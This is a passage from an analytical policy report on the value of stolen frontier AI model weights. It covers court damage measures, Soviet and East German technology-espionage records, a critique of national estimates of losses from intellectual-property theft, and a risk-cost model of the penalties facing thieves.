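An AI developer suing over stolen weights would probably ask for avoided cost. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that could range from $160 million for the final training run to $3.3 billion for full development. If a rival had built a competing product with the weights, the Second and Seventh Circuits would probably consider such a claim. If the rival had only used them internally, and then obeyed an injunction, the Second Circuit might allow little more than the developer's lost profits.

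If the thief published the weights, the developer would have a stronger claim to avoided cost, because the secret would be permanently lost. A court could therefore award billions of dollars even if the thief earned nothing and *V* was zero.

Avoided cost would also be much larger than the thief's gain in an ordinary commercial theft. If a rival gained $20 million before open-weight models caught up, a court using avoided cost would value the theft at $160 million, even if it counted only the final training run.

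## What the Soviet bloc saved by stealing Western technology

Courts rarely see what a government gains from theft, but the Soviet Union kept its own accounts. Each year its defence ministries reported how many roubles they had saved by using Western technology, much of it stolen. In 1981 a KGB officer began passing records of the programme to France. East Germany's intelligence service also left records, which two economists later used to estimate how spying had affected East German industry.

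### How the Soviet system worked

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the VPK also obtained Western technology for 12 defence industries. Weapons designers requested items such as the technical documents for a particular IBM computer. For each request it approved, the VPK set a priority and a maximum budget, and chose one or more collectors. The collectors included the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the foreign trade ministry, a state committee for science, and the intelligence services of Eastern European allies.

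The ministries then evaluated what they had received, and the VPK used their evaluations to compile a yearly report on the requests met and the roubles saved. It sent the report to the Communist Party's Central Committee and to the collectors' headquarters. The press report *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons* compared the VPK to a Sears catalogue store for the Soviet high command.

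The West learned about this from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov of the KGB, whom the French code-named "Farewell". According to Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* (1996), he photographed 4,000 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. Oleson (2024) gives a smaller figure of about 4,000 pages, and adds that Vetrov identified 250 of the KGB officers who collected technology in the West.

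The American government published the main figures in September 1985, in a paper that did not name the organisation that had prepared it. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence sent copies to recipients including a Senate aide and an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He hinted at the paper's origin by writing that they might "find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

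### What the Soviets reported

| Measure | Figure in the 1985 paper |
|---|---|
| Requests assigned each year, early 1980s | More than 3,500 |
| Share met each year, fully or partly | About one-third |
| Requests fully met, 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Material collected, 1976–80 | More than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents |
| Share used to improve military equipment | About 50% of the hardware and 20% of the documents |
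| Money reserved for purchases | About 500 million roubles a year |
| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review by an expert panel advising the American government, says that half of the requests were met in 1976–80. Both shares may be right, because the VPK could approve a failed request again the next year, so a larger share could be met over five years than in any single year.

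Each request that the collectors fully met saved about 400,000 roubles on average, but savings varied widely. The Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them 35 million roubles, almost 90 times the average, and about five years of development. The Soviets considered only 5% to 10% of the requests they met to be the most significant for military research, and the intelligence services met about 90% of those.

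The budgets for single requests are rare evidence of what a state was prepared to pay. The VPK allowed up to 170,000 roubles for components of a cruise missile's computer memory, and approved over 50,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system and over 200,000 for research on missile defence. These sums are far smaller than the 35 million that the radar documents saved, but the radar was an exceptional success, and the 1985 paper doesn't give the budget for obtaining those documents.

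The VPK set a much larger budget, 4.5 million roubles, for an American machine that tested memory chips. Copying the machine's design saved several hundred person-years of work. Elsewhere the paper equates savings of almost half a billion roubles with over 100,000 person-years, or a little under 5,000 roubles per person-year. At that rate, even 500 person-years would be worth only 2.5 million roubles. The VPK was apparently willing to pay more than the value of the labour it expected to save, although part of the budget may have been for extra machines to use in factories.

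### Savings for each rouble spent

If the VPK spent the whole fund in each of the five years, it spent 2.5 billion roubles to save 1.4 billion, or 56 kopecks for each rouble spent. But it may have spent less, because the fund was money held ready for purchases and the collectors met only about a third of the requests each year. If they also spent only a third of the money, the total cost was 0.83 billion roubles, and the VPK saved 1.7 roubles for each rouble spent.

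Neither calculation includes staff costs. The National Academies panel mentions an administrative structure of tens of thousands of people. If there were 20,000 and each cost 5,000 roubles a year, staff would have added half a billion roubles to the programme's costs over the five years.

| Assumed cost, 1976–80 | Roubles spent | Roubles saved per rouble spent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fund | 2.5 billion | 0.56 |
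| A third of the fund | 0.83 billion | 1.7 |
| A third of the fund, plus 20,000 staff | 1.33 billion | 1.05 |

These returns are surprisingly low for a programme that the 1985 paper calls a "success story". They suggest that the Soviets weren't running it mainly to save money. They don't show that the programme failed, because the savings include only research costs.

Converting the sums to dollars makes the comparison worse. The paper converts the fund at about $2.80 to the rouble, based on purchasing power, and the savings at about $1.60, based on what equivalent research would cost. At those rates, the fund is $7 billion over five years and the savings are $2.2 billion, or 32 cents saved for each dollar in the fund. The National Academies panel gives the American government's conversion rate for 1980 as $1.47. Converting only the fund at that rate reduces it to $3.7 billion and raises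 the return to 61 cents, so the result depends heavily on the choice of exchange rate.

Using one rate for both sums, or staying in roubles, avoids this problem but creates another. The savings were largely the wages of Soviet researchers, which the state paid in roubles, while Western goods usually had to be bought with foreign currency. The economist Philip Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that Soviet planners rationed foreign currency. A rouble's worth of it was therefore probably worth more to them than a rouble of wages, which would make the true return lower than the rouble figures imply.

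Other estimates were much larger. In 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* cited "conservative estimates" presented to Congress that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research and development. That claim isn't limited to 1976–80, but a longer period doesn't easily explain the gap. The Soviets reported saving about $640 million in 1980, and at that rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years.

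Valuing the work at American wages narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Under the paper's conversion, a year of a Soviet researcher's work was worth about $8,000. The 1.4 billion roubles imply 280,000 person-years of work, which would be worth about $11 billion if an American researcher cost $40,000 a year.

### Whether to believe the figures

Everyone who handled these numbers had a reason to make them large. Ministries that reported big savings could expect more help from the collectors, and the collectors could take credit for the savings. The National Academies panel warned that the people who wrote the Soviet documents may have wanted to impress their superiors. The American government was campaigning for tighter export controls, and Gates expected thousands of copies of the paper to reach defence contractors, foreign governments and others.

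The paper acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but considers the figures conservative, for good reasons. The figures cover only part of the technology acquired, probably leave out capital costs, and count a continuing benefit only once. For example, Western fibreglass technology saved 20 million roubles a year in making air tanks for submarines, but the total includes only the first year. Over ten years it would have saved 200 million roubles, a seventh of the reported total for the whole programme.

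The requests are weaker evidence of value. Hanson, who saw some of the Soviet files in the mid-1980s, writes that Soviet enterprises were keen on foreign machinery because domestic suppliers were often late and behind the West in technology. "Money was no object" either, since the plan funded any input it included. He is writing about legal imports, but weapons designers who sent wish lists to the VPK probably had the same incentives. The 1985 paper treats the 15% yearly growth in requests as a strong sign that the Soviets continued to depend on Western technology, but requests could also have grown because they cost the designers nothing.

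Not all of the savings came from theft. The collectors included trade officials and visiting scientists, and about 30% of the most significant acquisitions were apparently not subject to any Western control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* reports that a French official who studied Vetrov's papers thought it absurd that Soviet spies were getting their information largely from open sources. Stealing a document saved the Soviets very little if they could have got it from a library or a trade fair.

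The National Academies panel concluded that the United States had no persuasive analysis of how much the Soviets had saved. The Defense Department had commissioned a study to estimate the savings and what the West would have to spend to counter the resulting weapons, but the panel and the experts it consulted found the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing.

### Savings and capability

Avoided research cost (*K*) measures the gain only if the Soviets would otherwise have done the research, and the paper gives a reason to doubt that they would have. It says that Western technology cut up to five years from some projects, but that the time needed to field advanced weapons stayed about the same. The Soviets seem to have used the help to build better weapons on the usual schedule. The five years saved on the radar may therefore be the time they would have needed to match a design they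 might never have attempted alone.

In that case, the Soviet Union gained the military advantage of a better radar, and 35 million roubles is a poor measure of that advantage. A fighter that can find targets below it might be worth much more to an air force expecting a war, or almost nothing if the war never comes.

The technology did not close the general gap with the West. The National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use (civilian and military) technology and didn't appear to be catching up. But Soviet weapons in the field were often as modern as Western ones, partly because the armed forces had priority for scientists and equipment. The acquisitions may still have helped, since the Soviet Union might have fallen further behind without them. However, the panel thought that relying on outdated Western equipment might have preserved the lag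 or even widened it.

Copying was also difficult. American companies needed great care and a lot of time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even when they had every detail of the manufacturing process. The panel therefore thought that a few stolen samples of most products had little military significance. The exceptions were machines that could make large quantities of other equipment, and military items that the Soviets could study to counter them.

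CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a study of how the Soviets used imported technology, adds that engineers who take apart a foreign machine may understand what its designers did but be unable to improve on it, because they haven't done the design work themselves. By the time they have a working copy, the West may have a newer machine.

### East Germany's gains

Economists have firmer evidence from East Germany, where they can compare industries that received a lot of stolen information with industries that received little. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the flow of information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with the gap in total factor productivity between East and West Germany in each industry. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If spying helped, the gap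 should have narrowed more in the industries that received more information.

The study estimates that, without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version gave 10.3%, according to ITIF (2020), an American think tank on technology policy. ITIF also reports that West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's by then. The later estimate implies that it would have been about 4.2 times East Germany's without the spying. Espionage therefore made a real difference to East Germany but left most of the gap in place.

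Unlike the Soviet figures, this estimate doesn't rely on ministries to judge their own savings. It could still be too high if spies concentrated on industries that were going to improve anyway, because the government was also investing in them or buying equipment for them abroad. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the estimated effect of spying remained stable after the economists accounted for research spending and international trade. That makes an overestimate less likely, though they can't have measured everything else the government did for a favoured industry.

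The returns came mainly from a few high-quality pieces of information, much as only a small share of the VPK's acquisitions were among the most significant. Returns were also particularly large in industries already close to the West German level. An industry far behind has the most to learn but may lack the equipment and skills to use what spies send home.

ITIF cites a return of over 500 to 1 from the earlier version of the study, with a programme costing €11 million producing €5.8 billion in benefits. The highest return in the VPK calculation is 1.7 to 1. The East German figure compares a small programme budget with gains across the economy, while the Soviet one compares a large purchasing fund with avoided research costs, so the roughly 300-fold difference surely doesn't reflect the relative skill of East Germany's spies and the KGB. The 500 to 1 ratio is also a poor predictor of what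 a government would spend on its next operation. It is an average return, and a few very valuable pieces of information account for most of it. The next operation may find nothing comparable.

Historians rate the value of this spying lower than the economists do. *Out of Sight* (2008) uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to challenge the Stasi's reputation for success and the economic importance of its work. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that easy access to secrets discouraged East Germany from investing in its own research. In a *Science* news article quoted by OODA Loop, she says the country had early successes, such as copying IBM's 360 mainframe, but later tried to catch up in advanced computing and failed at great expense. A project to make a one-megabyte memory chip required far more spying and embargoed equipment than earlier projects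 had.

Glitz and Meyersson's results offer only limited support for the idea that theft displaced research. If spying had replaced a lot of useful research, its estimated benefits should have been larger with research spending held constant, but the estimate hardly changed. That test could still miss the harm Macrakis describes, because laboratories can keep their budgets while losing the habit of original work. In the same article, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

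## National estimates of losses from intellectual property theft

The best-known figures for the theft of American intellectual property (inventions, software, designs, brands and trade secrets) are national totals of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. These totals are a poor basis for estimating the value of one stolen model, because they rest on weaker evidence than court awards or even the Soviet ministries' reports of their savings do, and several of them trace back to guesses.

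### The $300 billion figure

The IP Commission (2013), a private bipartisan group of former officials, executives and academics, put losses from intellectual property theft at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It compared them to total American exports to Asia ($320 billion in 2012). That July, Gorton (2013), a member of the commission, told Congress that the loss was over $300 billion a year and that China caused roughly 50% to 80% of it.

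The Commission used the exports only to illustrate the size of the problem. It reached its total by reviewing other people's estimates and hearing from experts. One of those estimates came from General Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency, who said in 2010 that American intellectual property was worth about $5 trillion and that thieves took about $300 billion of it a year over computer networks. The Commission thought network theft was only part of the problem, so if Alexander was right, the Commission's total should have been well above $300 billion.

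A footnote in the Commission's report refers to an official counterintelligence report for 2002, which cited "private estimates" that economic espionage of all kinds cost as much as $300 billion a year "and rising". The same round number had therefore been used for a decade, for different crimes in different years, which suggests that people were repeating it rather than measuring losses.

The IP Commission cited one estimate with a clearer basis, from the US International Trade Commission, which put American companies' losses from infringement in China at $48.2 billion in 2009, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The range is wide because many companies couldn't calculate their losses. Gorton's percentages imply losses of $150 billion to $240 billion for China, three to five times the $48.2 billion estimate. The IP Commission admitted that the surveys it relied on might be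 flawed, but said they were "all that was available".

### From $225 billion to $600 billion

Four years later, the IP Commission's *The Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2017) gave a range and showed how it had reached it.

| Type of theft | Method | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | 20% of the $143 billion to $203 billion of fakes in trade | $29 billion | $41 billion |
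| Pirated software | 0.1% of America's $18 trillion GDP | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Trade secrets | 1% to 3% of GDP | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Total | | $227 billion | $599 billion |

The Commission guessed that 20% of fakes took the place of a genuine sale, but it calls the true share unknowable. It doesn't seem to have reduced its software estimate in a similar way, although many people who copy a program would never have paid for it. It left out patent infringement because it found no reliable data.

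None of these choices changes the total much, because trade-secret theft makes up 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one. If trade-secret theft cost 0.1% of GDP instead of 1% to 3%, the total would be $65 billion to $77 billion.

The upper figure has had the most publicity. The press release was headlined *Up to $600 Billion Dollars in American Intellectual Property Stolen Annually* (2017). A year later, in comments on proposed tariffs against China, the IP Commission (2018) told the government that the loss "likely reaches $600 billion annually". The Commission was now treating the top of the range as the likely value, though the calculation behind it hadn't changed.

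### One to three percent of GDP

The 1% to 3% estimate comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a non-profit that helps companies protect their secrets. Passman (2014), CREATe.org's chief executive, presented it to a Senate subcommittee in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*. PwC and CREATe.org had concluded that companies' own data on stolen secrets were too poor to add together, so they collected published estimates for other illegal activities and expressed each as a share of GDP.

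| Activity | Estimated cost or value |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees | 5% of world GDP |
| Illicit money flows out of developing countries | 3.7% of those countries' GDP |
| American tax evasion | 3.25% of US GDP |
| Corruption | 2.9% of world GDP |
| Black markets | 2.5% of world GDP |
| Illegal drug use in America | 1.4% of US GDP |
| Software piracy | 0.1% of world GDP |

They also included American spending on research and development, at 2.7% of GDP, as a guide to what trade secrets are worth. Most of these measures fell between 1% and 3% of GDP, which they took as a reasonable range for the theft of trade secrets. The IP Commission later multiplied that range by GDP.

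Only three of the seven illegal activities in the table fall between 1% and 3%. A fourth does if one compares illicit money flows with world GDP. The bigger problem is that the estimate is based on activities such as Americans' drug use and tax evasion, so it would stay the same if trade secret theft doubled or stopped.

The upper end is also hard to believe. A loss of 3% of GDP would mean that trade-secret theft costs the United States more each year than it spends on research and development. Losses that large are possible, since successful research can be worth several times its cost and some trade secrets, such as customer lists, don't come from research. But the study offers no direct evidence for them.

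*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a policy paper that criticises the proxy method, reports that legal settlements imply annual theft of around 0.0005% of American GDP, or $100 million. The bottom of the proxy range is 2,000 times higher. The settlement figure is surely too low, because most thefts never lead to a legal claim. In the Motorola case alone, the compensation left after appeal was about $136 million, excluding punitive damages, although it covered several years of sales. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between the settlement and proxy estimates.

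### The cybercrime reports

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, produced a third set of totals in a series of reports with McAfee, which sponsored the work and sells cybersecurity software. McAfee (2013) announced the first estimate, a loss of $100 billion a year to the American economy.

For that first report, CSIS looked for upper and lower limits on the cost of cybercrime by comparing it with car crashes, maritime piracy, theft by employees and the drug trade. These cost societies about 1% of national income on average. CSIS decided that cybercrime was unlikely to cost the world more than $600 billion, its figure for the drug trade.

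*Net Losses* (CSIS, 2014) used national figures for 51 countries, which together account for 80% of world income, and extrapolated a global total from them in three ways. Applying the loss rate of rich countries to the whole world gave $575 billion. Scaling up from all the countries with data gave $375 billion, and working region by region gave $445 billion. CSIS said none of these approaches was satisfactory.

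The national figures vary too much to be reliable. Germany's estimated losses were 1.6% of GDP and Japan's were 0.02%, an 80-fold difference between two rich industrial countries. CSIS thought Japanese officials might have missed two-thirds of their country's losses, but correcting for that would raise Japan's share only to 0.06%. For the European Union, the researchers found one estimate of $16 billion and another of nearly $1 trillion. In Lawfare's *New McAfee/CSIS Report on Cybercrime*, a participant in the launch wrote that the report's convincing finding was how poor the data were.

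The 2018 edition, *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* (Lewis 2018), is more useful for valuing stolen technology because it separates intellectual property from other cybercrime. It estimated that cybercrime of all kinds cost the world $445 billion to $600 billion a year. For intellectual property, Lewis estimated that Americans create $700 billion to $800 billion worth each year. He assumed that thieves took a similar share of this as in other cybercrime, and allowed for a 2015 agreement in which China and the United States promised not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. This gave American losses of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, about 1.5% of the new intellectual property, and worldwide losses of $50 billion to $60 billion.

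That estimate also depends on an assumed rate, and it conflicts with the same report's statement that intellectual property theft accounts for at least a quarter of the cost of cybercrime. A quarter would be at least $111 billion worldwide, about twice Lewis's figure.

Lewis's estimate conflicts even more with the one William Evanina, the American counterintelligence chief, gave in November 2015. Evanina put the cost of economic espionage through hacking at $400 billion a year, more than thirty times Lewis's figure for nearly the same crime. The IP Commission accepted Evanina's figure, saying it had found no evidence against it. Lewis thought the agreement with China might have saved the United States as much as $15 billion a year, which explains very little of the gap.

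### How one answer can dominate a survey

Asking victims what they lost is often no better than borrowing percentages from the drug trade. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that a few victims suffer most of the losses, so a survey can represent the population well and still misestimate total losses. If one person among 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss per person, or $10 billion to an estimate for 200 million adults.

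The same thing can happen with trade secrets. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 of a country's 200,000 companies. Twenty companies report losing $100,000 each, one reports losing $50 million, and the others report nothing. The losses add up to $52 million, or $52,000 per company surveyed, which implies a national loss of $10.4 billion. The one company's $50 million loss accounts for $10 billion of that estimate, or 96%.

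That company may have honestly reported the $50 million it spent developing the secret, even if it lost only $5 million in profit. Honest answers could easily differ this much, since TriZetto's estimates for the secrets that Syntel took differed by much more than a factor of ten. Using lost profit would cut the national figure to $1.4 billion. If the researchers had happened not to pick that company, they would have reported $0.4 billion.

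Large errors in survey answers tend to push loss estimates up, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much they can overstate one. Florêncio and Herley cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, in which the researchers discarded two of about 5,000 responses as unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, tripling it. If victims are rarer than people who exaggerate, false answers can outweigh true ones in a survey of any size.

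Surveys can also miss losses, since companies may not know about a theft or may refuse to discuss it. The critique therefore shows that surveys are a poor way to estimate the total, but not that the true total is low.

### Official figures without a source

Some widely quoted totals have no study behind them. In *Intellectual Property* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for the origins of three official estimates of losses from counterfeiting.

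The FBI said in a 2002 press release that American businesses lost $200 billion to $250 billion a year, but it had no record of the data or method behind the estimate. The customs service published an estimate of $200 billion and 750,000 jobs lost. In 2009 it told its staff to stop using those numbers, but another part of the Department of Homeland Security kept using them. The car parts industry attributed an estimate of $3 billion to the Federal Trade Commission, but nobody at the agency could remember producing it.

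The practice continued after the review. Four years later, CSIS cited a loss of $200 billion to $250 billion from intellectual property theft and credited the figure to the Commerce Department. It is probably the same figure as the FBI's.

GAO also showed how much a total depends on the price assigned to each item. Customs officers seized a shipment of fake sunglasses that was worth $12,146 by one measure and $7.9 million at the manufacturer's suggested retail price, 650 times as much. The number of lost sales is also uncertain. In one study of American students that GAO reviewed, five illegal music downloads replaced only one purchase, so counting every download as a lost sale would have overstated the loss fivefold. GAO concluded that it could not produce a credible national estimate.

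### From a national total to one model

Even an accurate total would be weak evidence about *V*, because it measures victims' losses, not thieves' gains. Cybercrime totals also include the cost of cleanup and better security, none of which goes to the thief. In an Italian study that CSIS cites, direct losses were $875 million, while recovery and missed opportunities cost $8.5 billion.

An average loss is no guide to the value of an exceptional asset either. Lewis imagines a country where ten companies lose a total of $100 a year. The average is $10, but two companies lose $50 each and the rest lose almost nothing. Frontier weights would be among the rare large losses. Nobody can calculate the average loss per trade secret theft, because an estimate based on a share of GDP doesn't include the number of thefts. If the IP Commission's $180 billion came from 100,000 thefts a year, the average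 would be $1.8 million. If it came from a million thefts, the average would be $180,000. Neither average would help to value a model that cost $160 million to train.

The totals also combine crimes that have little in common. The IP Commission's total counts both fake handbags and stolen chip designs, and the CSIS total includes bank fraud and ransom payments. Lewis estimates that intellectual property theft accounts for only about a tenth of the cost of cybercrime. Stolen model weights would belong with trade secrets, but that category also includes customer lists and sales data, which, unlike model weights, a thief can use without a data centre.

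### What the totals are good for

Most of these figures were known to be rough when they were published, but there was a reason to publish them anyway. The CREATe.org and PwC study describes its national estimate as a guide for policy, awareness and advocacy that is "less relevant to individual companies". Passman told the senators that the problem was massive "whatever the exact number". GAO rejected the official estimates but still found that research on particular industries pointed to a sizeable problem. Victims also underreport these crimes. Lewis cites a British estimate that they report only 13% of cybercrimes.

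This is a fair argument for paying attention to the problem. Even if the true American loss were a tenth of the IP Commission's lower figure, it would be more than $22 billion a year, enough to justify better laws and better data. But it is a much weaker argument for using the totals to set security spending, which depends on whether the loss is $22 billion or $600 billion.

The totals may still affect an attacker's calculation through *R*, the risk cost. The IP Commission says its first report led Congress to let the president freeze the assets of foreigners who steal trade secrets by hacking. President Obama issued an order authorizing such freezes in April 2015, but by December 2016 the government had not used it against anyone for stealing intellectual property.

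## Arrest, sanctions, retaliation and exposure as costs to the attacker

An unused sanctions order does little to deter anyone, because attackers respond to the penalties they expect to face. So far *R*, the risk cost, has been an assumed number, such as the $2 million in the first example of a rival firm. An analyst can estimate it as

*R = d × (a × H + T)*

where *d* is the chance that somebody discovers the operation, *a* is the chance that they then attribute it to the right attacker, *H* is the harm the attacker suffers if they do, and *T* is the value of the tools and access that the attacker loses on discovery. The attacker loses *T* even if nobody works out who was responsible.

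*H* is an average over everything the victim and its government might do, including doing nothing. Attribution also has to be good enough to act on, and investigators may be fairly sure who broke in but still lack evidence they can show to a court or an ally.

The thief's plans for the stolen model affect *d*. Selling it openly makes discovery likely, while an intelligence service that uses it in secret may never be caught.

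### Prison and seizure

For a criminal group, *H* is mostly prison, which can be valued at what the members would pay to avoid it. Suppose the five members of a gang would each pay $400,000, or $2 million in total, and that discovery would make $50,000 worth of tools and accounts useless. If the gang plans to extort the developer, *d* is 100%, because it has to announce the theft. With a 10% chance of arrest, *R* is $250,000, which is the $50,000 plus 10% of $2 million.

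That is ten times the $25,000 TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code. If its members valued their freedom at the same $2 million, they would lose on average whenever the chance of arrest was above 1.25%, even with a guaranteed buyer and free tools. People who sell stolen code at that price presumably either live where they don't expect to be arrested or haven't considered the risk carefully.

If the police seize the proceeds of the theft, the loss reduces *V*, because a failed theft has no proceeds to seize. If they also seize the gang's earlier savings, that additional loss counts toward *H*.

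Governments can also punish the people who buy from thieves. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its Russian owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates for brokering trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). A broker who can't use foreign banks will probably pay thieves less, which lowers *V* for criminals whom no police force can arrest.

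### A firm with large foreign sales

A company has more to lose than a gang. Suppose a firm makes $200 million a year in profit from sales abroad. If a developer proves that the firm stole its model, the firm might lose half of those sales for three years. A court might award damages and issue an injunction against the firm's product. The American government might also put the firm on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. That would make it hard for the firm to buy American technology, which could delay its products at home.

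| Harm to the firm | Size | Chance if attributed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost foreign sales | $300 million | 30% | $90 million |
| Damages and injunction | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Export blacklisting | $500 million | 20% | $100 million |
| Total (*H*) | | | $240 million |

With a 50% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of attribution if discovered, and $2 million in lost tools and access, *R* is $61 million. A model worth $50 million to this firm wouldn't be worth stealing even if the theft itself cost nothing and were certain to succeed.

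For a firm that sells only at home and buys only local chips, *H* might be $4 million, which would lower *R* to $2 million, the figure in the first example. The penalties depend on the size of the company's exposed business rather than on what it stole, so a large exporter has much less reason to steal than a start-up with the same use for the model.

The $61 million is probably too high in one respect, because penalties arrive late. Motorola, for example, sued Hytera nine years after the copying started. If the whole $240 million came five years after the theft, a firm that discounts future losses at 10% a year would count it as $149 million, which would reduce *R* to about $38 million.

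Blacklisting can come faster than a court case. The Commerce Department cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, from American equipment in 2018, more than five years before a federal judge acquitted it of stealing Micron's designs. The harm can also spread to a company's suppliers and subsidiaries. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that argues for such measures, predicts that a listing would discourage cloud providers and chip distributors from dealing with the company. It also describes a rule, paused until November 2026, that would extend the restrictions to any business at least 50% owned by a listed one.

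The 20% chance in the table is harder to defend. By June 2026, a panel of American agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. If the chance were 5%, *R* would drop from $61 million to about $42 million.

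### Sanctions for stealing secrets

The United States also has a law written for this purpose, U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorises sanctions on foreigners who engage in significant theft of American trade secrets. When it passed, the IP Commission welcomed it as a way to "fundamentally change the calculus for individual bad actors". President Biden signed it in January 2023, but the government first used it more than three years later, against Operation Zero.

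In October 2026 the US government used PAIPA in an AI case, sanctioning five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, blocks their property under American jurisdiction and bars them from American banking and currency dealing. It also prohibits Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

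One of the five sanctioned firms was Ding's own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and the others were the venture capital firm MiraclePlus and related funds. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) explains that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. Ding's start-up probably had very little to lose in America, but an investor with stakes in many other companies may have a lot to lose there. If investors come to expect sanctions like these, they may charge more to fund a company with suspicious technology, or refuse to fund it.

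It is unclear how much these sanctions hurt. OFAC lists two of the funds under the alias "Miracle Plus RMB Fund", which suggests they raise yuan and may not need American banks. The sanctions also came more than four years after Ding began copying files in May 2022.

### What a state can lose

For a state, *H* consists of sanctions, the expulsion of its diplomats and spies, and retaliation, which may mean a cyberattack on its own networks. A state can't be imprisoned and rarely has customers to lose. Suppose an intelligence agency sees a 10% chance of sanctions that would cost the country $1 billion, for an expected harm of $100 million. If it expects another $20 million of harm from expulsions and $30 million from retaliation, *H* is $150 million.

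*T* may matter as much to a state as punishment does, because developers are likely to tighten their security after a theft. Say the agency hopes to gain $300 million from a second theft, and discovery of the first would cut its chance of success from 40% to 10%. Discovery then costs it $90 million in lost opportunities, plus perhaps $10 million in tools that no longer work. With a 50% chance of discovery and a 60% chance of attribution after that,

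*R = 0.5 × (0.6 × $150 million + $100 million) = $95 million*

More than half of this, $50 million, comes from lost tools and access, which the analyst has to be careful not to count twice. If *V* is the value of a series of thefts, reduced by the chance that the developer shuts the intruder out, it already accounts for the lost opportunities, so they don't belong in *T*.

The Soviet Union suffered this kind of harm after Colonel Vetrov exposed its collectors. Weiss, who worked on the American response, wrote that the CIA fed defective designs to the KGB's technology network before the United States and its allies broke it up. An agency that doesn't know it has been exposed may therefore go on collecting material that harms it.

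### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

The best-known attempt to punish a state for commercial hacking began in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with breaking into American companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity. None of the five has stood trial in America. The charges did little direct harm to the officers or their unit. The officers can't safely travel to countries that might extradite them, and the unit lost some of its anonymity.

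In August 2015, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to sanction Chinese companies under the asset-freezing order President Obama had issued that April. In September, Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to help its own companies.

Two security companies disagreed about what happened afterwards. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. FireEye reported in June 2016 that it was seeing far fewer intrusions by China-based groups.

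FireEye also found that the decline had started around mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The timing fits the indictment, but FireEye listed other likely causes, including a reorganisation of the Chinese military and public exposure of hacking groups. It thought the remaining operations were more focused and still successful.

A security company can count only the intrusions it detects. If hackers carry out 100 operations and the company detects half, its count is 50. The count would fall to 25 if the hackers halved their activity, or if they stayed as active but halved their chance of detection. The two explanations have opposite consequences for *R*. Hackers who do less have been deterred, while hackers who hide better face a lower risk cost on every later operation, though the extra care probably raises *C*.

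Any restraint didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain by keeping the agreement. Most likely, pressure reduced some commercial hacking for a few years, and China also shifted to quieter methods. Lewis's estimate that the agreement saved the United States up to $15 billion a year is an upper limit, and nobody measured the effect directly.

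The agreement dealt with theft for commercial advantage but not spying for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not have covered much of what makes frontier weights attractive to a state.

### After the distillation accusations

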